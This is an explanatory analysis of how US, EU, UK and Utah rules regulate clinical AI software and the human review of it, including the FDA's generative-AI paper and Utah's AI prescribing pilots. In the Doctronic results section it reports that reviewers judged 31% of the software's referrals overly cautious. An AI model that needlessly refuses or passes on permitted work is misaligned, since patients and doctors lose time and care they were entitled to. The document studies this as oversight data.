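US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. A language model sold for drafting letters is probably not a device, but the same model sold for adjusting insulin doses would be. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status even when the technology stays the same.

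The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. A 510(k) application for software often relies on tests of its accuracy on past records, so a product may be cleared without a trial showing that patients do better with it.

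The FDA authorises a product for a particular use, so it can limit how much the software decides. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the example of UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the result, and a clinician supervises.

### When decision support is exempt

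In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
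4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes IDx-DR and ChestLink, which read images. The third excludes software that advises patients directly. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in tests. The FDA also considers whether the clinician has time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. Clinicians may not have time in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions generally remains a device.

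The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under this policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, the product is still legally a device, but its developer can sell it without authorisation while the policy lasts.

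The fourth condition is the closest US device law comes to requiring human control. It requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that their review catches errors. Physicians sometimes accepted wrong answers from CORA because of its citations, and a product like it might satisfy the condition and still mislead its users. The exemption also sets no minimum accuracy, and the FDA does not check exempt products before sale.

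Regulators have good reason to exempt simple tools from authorisation. A doctor can easily check a table of drug interactions, and requiring authorisation for every such tool would cost a lot and prevent little harm. The case for exempting language models is weaker, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its answer.

Clinicians may also soon get less information about the software in their hospital's records system. ONC, the federal office that certifies these systems, had required their developers to manage the risks of predictive tools and provide "source attributes", including how each tool was developed and tested. A rule published in October 2026 drops both requirements, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December. Developers can still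 volunteer the information, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will need to require it in the contract.

Software that hospitals build for themselves, like San Diego's sepsis alert, does not fit device law well because nobody sells it. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

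### Which changes need a new review

A developer that changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or substantially alters its intended use. This rule is a poor fit for machine learning because a developer may want to retrain a model every few months.

A predetermined change control plan lets a developer get permission for changes in advance. The developer describes the changes and how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the regulator approves the plan, the developer can make any change that follows it without a new application. For example, the developer of a sepsis alert could plan to retrain the model every year and release the new version only if it caught at least 80% of cases in fresh records, with no more than four false alarms for each true one. Extending the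 alert from adults to children would generally need a new application.

The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Under these plans, the FDA controls the rule for making changes instead of each change. This works only for changes the developer can foresee and test, which may not include a supplier's updates to a foundation model.

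Congress may loosen the process further. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, the PATIENT AI Act, that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The bill would also settle which AI products the FDA oversees and which ONC oversees. Cassidy's committee expects rolling review to get better versions to patients, though hospitals can take years to install a new version, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

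### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI accepts open-ended questions, can give different answers to similar questions, and changes whenever someone updates the model, the instructions or the guardrails. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this makes it impractical to test every possible input. On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper with 26 questions about what to do instead.

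The FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches discussed in the paper. Covington points out that a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general led to an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years later. The next step may be quicker this time. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

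The FDA suggests assessing risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples:

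| What the software does | Level of independence | Risk on the FDA's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Information | Low |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Information that directs action | High |
| Advises how to adjust long-acting insulin | Information that directs action | High |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Fully autonomous | Lower than for the stroke order |
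| Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Fully autonomous | Higher than for the antibiotics |

Software that only gives advice can be high-risk. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by what it tells the user to do, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive. The agency would assess conversations over several turns, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Software for patients might count as riskier, because patients are less able to check the output. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure, so a developer could not make its product look safe by having it always recommend the most cautious step.

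The grid is a sensible way to decide which products need the most evidence, but it assumes that supervision makes software safer. Lenz compares it to the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, more autonomy means less supervision, which makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The experiments on human review suggest that the benefit of supervision depends on the reviewer, so the FDA would need evidence about the clinician and the software together to measure it.

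The axes also leave out how many patients use the product. A rare error in software that millions use may harm more people than a frequent error at one clinic.

Covington also points out that the FDA does not explain which generative products are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. A developer could place its product on the grid and still not know what study to run.

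### Testing software like a doctor

Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every case she will see, so they test her knowledge and skills and then have her practise under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar approach, which it calls competency assessment, for generative AI devices. The developer would first put the device through standard tests outside the clinic (benchmarking) and then show that it performs as intended in realistic conditions (clinical confirmation).

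Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, communicating |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers when the wording changes, performance across groups of patients |
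| Agentic skills | Planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool fails, stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

The last group applies to agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps and may use other software. The communication tests would also measure automation bias, so the FDA recognises that how software presents its answer affects the person reading it.

The developer would test the product as it intends to sell it, including the instructions and screen, not just the foundation model. The developer would also set the methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever grades the answers, whether people or another language model, would have to be independent of the developers of both the product and the foundation model. Public benchmarks are convenient for comparing products, but the FDA notes that they may be unrepresentative or too easy, and that the model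 may have seen the questions in training.

A high benchmark score does not show what happens when a tired patient describes her symptoms badly. The FDA therefore describes five methods of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour. The developer can run the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside normal care, have it talk to trained actors, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial. The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study.

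Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the developer also needs something to compare the device with. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. A device could do better than the median clinician and still make errors that a panel would catch, so the choice of standard partly determines how much risk patients have to accept.

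The number of test cases matters as well, because it takes many cases to rule out rare but severe errors before sale. Suppose a device makes a severe error with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The probability that it makes none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this is below 5%, a test with no severe errors is strong evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. Setting it to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. A test of 300 cases without a severe error therefore only rules out rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without one. Lenz expects sample sizes to be one of the main difficulties, and the FDA has asked how developers should set them.

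Lenz is not convinced that the new vocabulary helps, because she sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. She also thinks the FDA has skipped a more basic step. Pass marks are supposed to come from a specification of what the device should do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for software whose answers vary.

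### Relying on monitoring after sale

The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the developer monitors the product more closely afterwards. The developer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for signs of declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision.

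Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, argues strongly for less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers later versions and the patients who use the product, so it can find failures nobody predicted. These are good reasons to require monitoring, but they do not show that it can replace much of the testing before sale.

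Monitoring detects a problem only after patients have been exposed to it. Suppose a device handles 100,000 cases a year and makes a severe error in 0.3% of them. It would have about a 41% chance of completing a 300-case test without a severe error. Once on sale, it would make about 25 severe errors a month. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of its outputs and recognised every error they saw, they would still have a 78% chance of finding none in the first month. A larger sample would catch the problem sooner but cost more. A developer could also introduce the device gradually, so that fewer patients are at risk while evidence accumulates.

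The FDA also needs the power to act on what monitoring finds. Lenz thinks some of the proposed controls after sale may require new legal authority, while those before sale seem to fit existing processes. She adds that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to provide updates. That would leave much of the control after sale with the developer, which has the best data but also a commercial reason to interpret them favourably.

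The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file for products that run on another company's model. In it, the supplier would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its commitments to announce updates. Product developers could refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each developer would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose, which is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme.

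### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes and calls them "a meaningful conceptual advance". The Chamber wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA to keep clinician oversight and practical feasibility central.

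In an earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies preferred the FDA's existing rules to new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. Companies also have an interest in lighter testing before sale. If the FDA allowed lighter testing and companies resisted new duties after sale, the agency would be accepting more uncertainty without getting the monitoring meant to make up for it.

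### States license doctors and the FDA authorises devices

US states license doctors, define what counts as practising medicine and discipline people who do it badly or without a licence. The FDA authorises products. Federal law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a lawfully marketed device for a patient, so a doctor can use the device for a purpose that its maker is not allowed to advertise.

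This division works reasonably well when a doctor uses a tool, because the state oversees the doctor and the FDA oversees the tool. Software that takes a patient's history, makes a diagnosis and prescribes a drug falls under both jurisdictions. It is a device because its maker intends it for diagnosis and treatment, and it does work that state law reserves for licensed people.

Neither federal nor state permission replaces the other. FDA clearance does not give software a licence to prescribe. A state can relax its own rules, as Utah has done for its prescribing pilots, but it cannot exempt a product from federal device law. Federal drug law also depends on state licensing, since a prescription must come from a practitioner legally allowed to administer the drug.

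At an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI, panel members disagreed about whether the agency, the manufacturer or the health system should be accountable for these devices. RAPS reports that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. That objection makes sense when a licensed doctor makes the decision. But when software decides alone, the division can leave a gap, because there may be no licensed person whose judgement the state can examine, and a regulator that looks only at technical performance may not examine the software's judgement either. The FDA's interest in competency tests can be read as an attempt to fill this gap with a device rule that resembles licensing.

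### Medicare's roadmap and the wish for one national rule

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) run Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. On 13 November 2026, CMS published an eight-page roadmap for AI in healthcare, which the Trump administration calls clinical super intelligence. The National Law Review describes the roadmap as aspirational and non-binding. The roadmap does not require anyone to adopt AI, and CMS says that AI will not replace the relationship between doctor and patient.

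CMS wants to begin with low-risk uses of clinical AI and allow more autonomy as evidence accumulates. It proposes to judge the software by whether it is "better than today". Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that CMS accepts that AI can invent facts, treat groups unequally and expose private data, but wants to weigh those risks against the delays and avoidable errors of current care. This is a reasonable starting point, because demanding perfect software could leave patients with worse care.

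"Today" is hard to define. Without the software, someone who cannot get an appointment for three months may get no care at all, while a patient with a good specialist would get much better care than average. An improvement on average can also hide harm to some patients. If software cut the error rate from 10% to 8% for nine patients in ten but raised it to 15% for the rest, the overall rate would still fall to 8.7%.

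CMS's roadmap cites a study in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases, while practising physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or search tools got about 20% right. The result suggests that the software is good at hard diagnostic puzzles, but it doesn't show how much better it would be than doctors working normally.

To apply the standard, CMS would also need good data on current care and the software's results. Officials seem wary of asking for much data. At an industry event covered in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*, one said they did not want to build "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". Less reporting saves hospitals work but makes it harder to tell whether care has improved.

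CMS would like a national standard to replace separate state rules on clinical AI, which would let developers build one product for the whole country. Illinois, for example, has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, while Utah has relaxed its rules for prescribing. A single standard would end some of these conflicts, but it would also end the chance to compare results between states. At the FDA's advisory meeting, Peter Elkin, who chairs the department of biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, argued that local governance probably matters more than national because "value sets are often local". The choice of an alert threshold supports his point, since it can depend on local values.

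The roadmap cannot override state law by itself. The National Law Review suggests that the FDA's competency-based approach may preempt state requirements that differ from the FDA's. Existing device law preempts some state requirements, but courts have applied that preemption mainly to devices that went through full premarket approval, which few AI products do. Because the preemption concerns requirements for the product, replacing state rules on who may practise medicine would probably take an act of Congress.

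### What payment rewards

A legal product can still go unused if nobody pays for it. Bettelheim reports that clinical AI has no single standard payment route and that healthcare providers say Medicare's existing categories are too narrow. Health systems have therefore favoured AI for administration, where the savings are more reliable. Medicare began to recognise software as a medical service in a payment rule in November 2026, but officials are still working out what some of these services are worth.

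Payment for each service often depends on a clinician's work. If a hospital gets paid only when a doctor interprets an image, it loses that income when software replaces her, so it has a reason to keep her involved even if she adds little. The incentive reverses if Medicare sets a price based on a doctor's labour and software then does most of the work, because the provider keeps what it saves on labour while Medicare overpays.

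CMS is also experimenting with a ten-year model, ACCESS, that pays digital health companies according to patients' outcomes instead of the services they deliver (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). A company in such a programme can choose the cheapest way to reach the target outcomes, which may be software with very little human review.

To see how this affects control, suppose a programme pays *P* for each patient who reaches a blood pressure target. Review by a clinician costs *c* per patient and raises the probability of reaching the target by Δ. The company gains from review only if

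*P* × Δ > *c*

If CMS pays $400 for each patient who reaches the target and review costs $60 per patient (both figures are illustrative), the company profits from review only if it raises the share of patients who reach the target by more than 15 percentage points. Review that prevents a rare but dangerous drug interaction might hardly affect blood pressure, so the payment would give the company almost no reason to provide it. CMS could correct this by deducting money for serious harms or by requiring some review as a condition of payment.

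Payment can also encourage developers to seek FDA authorisation. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Bets on Tech as US Healthcare Hits 'Inflection Point'*, officials describe RAPID, a pathway in which the evidence for FDA review also supports Medicare coverage. It applies to certain class II and III devices that the FDA has designated as breakthroughs. A developer might get paid as little as 60 days after the FDA's decision. Decision support that stays exempt from device rules cannot use this pathway.

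### The European Union: oversight by design and in use

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic and treatment software needs such an assessment. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

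Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The Act does not require a person to approve every medical output, so an autonomous system can comply if someone can supervise it and intervene effectively.

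Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a hospital, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

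Articles 14 and 26 are closer to how control works in practice than a rule that simply requires a clinician in the loop. Article 14 reflects the fact that a doctor cannot override what the screen doesn't let her see, and Article 26 that she needs the hospital's support. But neither article sets a minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch or explicitly guarantees her time to check the AI's output, though "support" could include it. The trial of trained doctors in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection.

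The AI Act adds to device law instead of replacing it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale. A provider can combine the documentation for both laws, and the same outside body can assess compliance with both. But device law deals mainly with manufacturers, so Article 26 adds much more to hospitals' obligations than Article 14 adds to developers'.

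These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The rules for separately listed uses, including emergency triage, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

For medical devices, the duties could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising device law to move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products. The Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, though the Commission could add AI requirements through device law. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change. It would reduce the duplicate rules that device makers have long complained about. But unless the new rules included something like Article 26, hospitals could lose the explicit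 duty to give the people who oversee a device enough training, authority and support.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device under regulations from 2002. Those regulations put some software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. Great Britain still accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so EU decisions affect what British hospitals can buy.

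Other bodies control how people use the product. The General Medical Council regulates doctors, and in England the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and clinics. The NHS in England has separate safety standards for the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it. Both must manage clinical risks and keep a written safety case. Articles 14 and 26 divide duties in a similar way, although the NHS standards cover health software in general rather than human oversight specifically.

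The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The Commission asked for evidence on how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as AI products change, and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. Its recommendations are not binding. The MHRA can change its guidance in response, but changes to the 2002 regulations need legislation.

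The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test how to gather evidence on AI devices that are not well covered by existing rules. This lets the MHRA learn about a product before writing general rules for its type. But a hospital that wants to let such a product make decisions alone must still comply with the rest of UK law, including the radiation rules on who signs X-ray reports.

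## When can a doctor's review be reduced? The prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah allows a few companies to prescribe with AI and to reduce doctors' review in stages. At first, a doctor checks every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy (prior review). If the results are good enough, doctors check prescriptions only after they are sent (later review), and eventually check only a sample. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the pilots. It can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

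The first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that runs a chatbot for health questions and sells video visits with doctors. No other state had approved a programme in which AI legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

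### What Doctronic may renew

Doctronic and the state signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) in October 2025, and it is final despite its title. The software may renew a Utah resident's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original drug list had 192 entries, from vitamins and asthma inhalers to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

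A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy with a note that it came from AI. If not, a doctor takes over. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to one.

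Utah normally requires a licence to authorise a prescription. For this pilot, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Under a third waiver, the Division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient.

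A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the third waiver. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

### Three stages

Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's software is decision support in the first stage, because a doctor decides on every case, and becomes an autonomous system in the second.

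The signed text set the first stage at 250 patients in total, though some early reports, such as JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, described it as 250 renewals for each drug class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a group of medications now moves to the second stage only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves.

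Requiring 250 reviews for each group of drugs is a large improvement. The drug list has nine classes, so if each class is a group, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class has moved to the next stage. Under the old rule, common blood pressure drugs could have supplied most of the 250 cases, and blood thinners could have moved to the next stage after doctors had reviewed very few prescriptions for them.

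The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't set a figure that the company must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce did set figures in a later agreement covering Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The rate at which doctors agree with that software must be above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000.

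### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The software passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

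If the 97% refers to the recommended renewals, 1,000 requests would divide roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Software recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Software referred the case, doctor thought this right | 193 |
| Software referred the case, doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

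The 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted were not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may just have wanted more information. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found weaknesses, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

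Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and the company has an interest in moving to the next stage. The state has begun an independent evaluation. The 97% figure is also biased in the software's favor. The second doctor apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. If second doctors had also checked the renewals the first doctors accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those.

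In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, officials pointed out that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible because doctors often differ about whether to renew a drug. However, the experiments on automation bias suggest that a doctor who has already seen the software's recommendation may be more inclined to accept it. Some reviewers could instead decide before they see the recommendation.

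Neither Doctronic's 91% agreement rate nor the more generous 97% meets Legion's 98% standard. The two companies may count agreement differently, but the comparison shows why the state should set a required agreement rate for Doctronic before deciding whether to reduce review.

Officials described the software's caution as good. It makes an unsafe renewal less likely, but it also takes up patients' and doctors' time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The software would then probably approve some of the 193 rightly referred cases as well as the 87 others. The earlier reviews would also be weaker evidence, because they covered a more cautious version. The state should require a new round of prior review after any change that makes the software approve more requests.

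Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. In its October 2026 FAQ, the state explained how a group of drugs can move to the next stage, but named none that had.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, consider the dose, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this, patients might stay on outdated or poorly chosen drugs for months or years.

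The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, reminded the board that its role is advisory, and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

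The state was right that the pilot's first stage posed little immediate danger, but this did not answer the objections to the later stages, which are the pilot's purpose. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement between doctors and software does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

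In response to the dispute, the state set up a working group with the board and took two drugs off Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The state also began counting the 250 prescriptions by medication group.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, proposed further safeguards for drugs that stayed on the list. Before each refill of any of three blood thinners, the software would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and refer any worrying answer to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the memo proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed that Doctronic remove a clause denying liability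 for malpractice.

In the memo, the office then considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. This requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot could help most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office preferred a softer rule: Doctronic would recommend that patients share their record or have a free video visit, and would note the reason if they declined.

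Part of the case for this softer rule is weak. The office argued that the list already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo it asks for laboratory results for several drugs on the list, and says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug that Doctronic may renew. A patient could easily be unaware that their kidneys have got worse, or forget to mention it.

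### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which software issues first prescriptions. An adult with mild to moderate acne scans their face with an app and answers questions about their health. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The software is not allowed to prescribe pills. Fixed rules block or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have another condition that makes the treatment unsuitable.

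News reports disagree about how doctors will review these prescriptions. According to HealthDay, doctors will review them in advance for the first 100 patients, review them weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then check at least 10% each month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at about 500 patients, but that may be the total for the first two stages. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily review after the fact, followed by weekly sampling.

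The state's description supports HealthDay's account of the timing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes weekly review after the fact, then monthly review of samples of at least 10%, with immediate review of every reported adverse event. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To leave that stage, the software must reach at least 95% agreement and miss none of the conditions that should block a prescription "across hundreds of cases". A first stage of 100 patients seems too small to provide hundreds of cases, unless a patient can count more than once.

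| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels |
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions in each group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
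| Agreement needed to leave the first stage | No figure in the agreement | More than 98% | At least 95% |

In the same month, Utah approved a pilot with August AI, whose software refills prescriptions for long-term conditions. As in Doctronic's pilot, a clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and a doctor reviews every refill at first. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce that review.

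Nolla's software makes a harder judgement than August AI's, because no clinician has diagnosed the patient or seen how they respond to the drug. But its mistakes are likely to do less harm. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, which stops when the patient stops using it, while a wrongly renewed heart or diabetes drug can put someone in hospital. A shorter first stage is therefore reasonable for Nolla.

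Nolla was also the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This makes the results more credible than those of a company that evaluates its own software. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* says Nolla reported more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, just above the pass mark. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet very high standards, and that he doubts it can meet them.

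### What a few hundred reviews can show

As with tests before a device goes on sale, if *n* reviews find no serious errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 250 reviews in the first stage, that limit is 1.2%, or up to 120 serious errors a month if the software later handled 10,000 renewals a month. If the next 1,000 reviews also found none, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 24 errors a month.

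Rare errors will probably not appear at all, as the same arithmetic shows:

| True error rate | Chance of at least one in 250 cases | Chance of at least one in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
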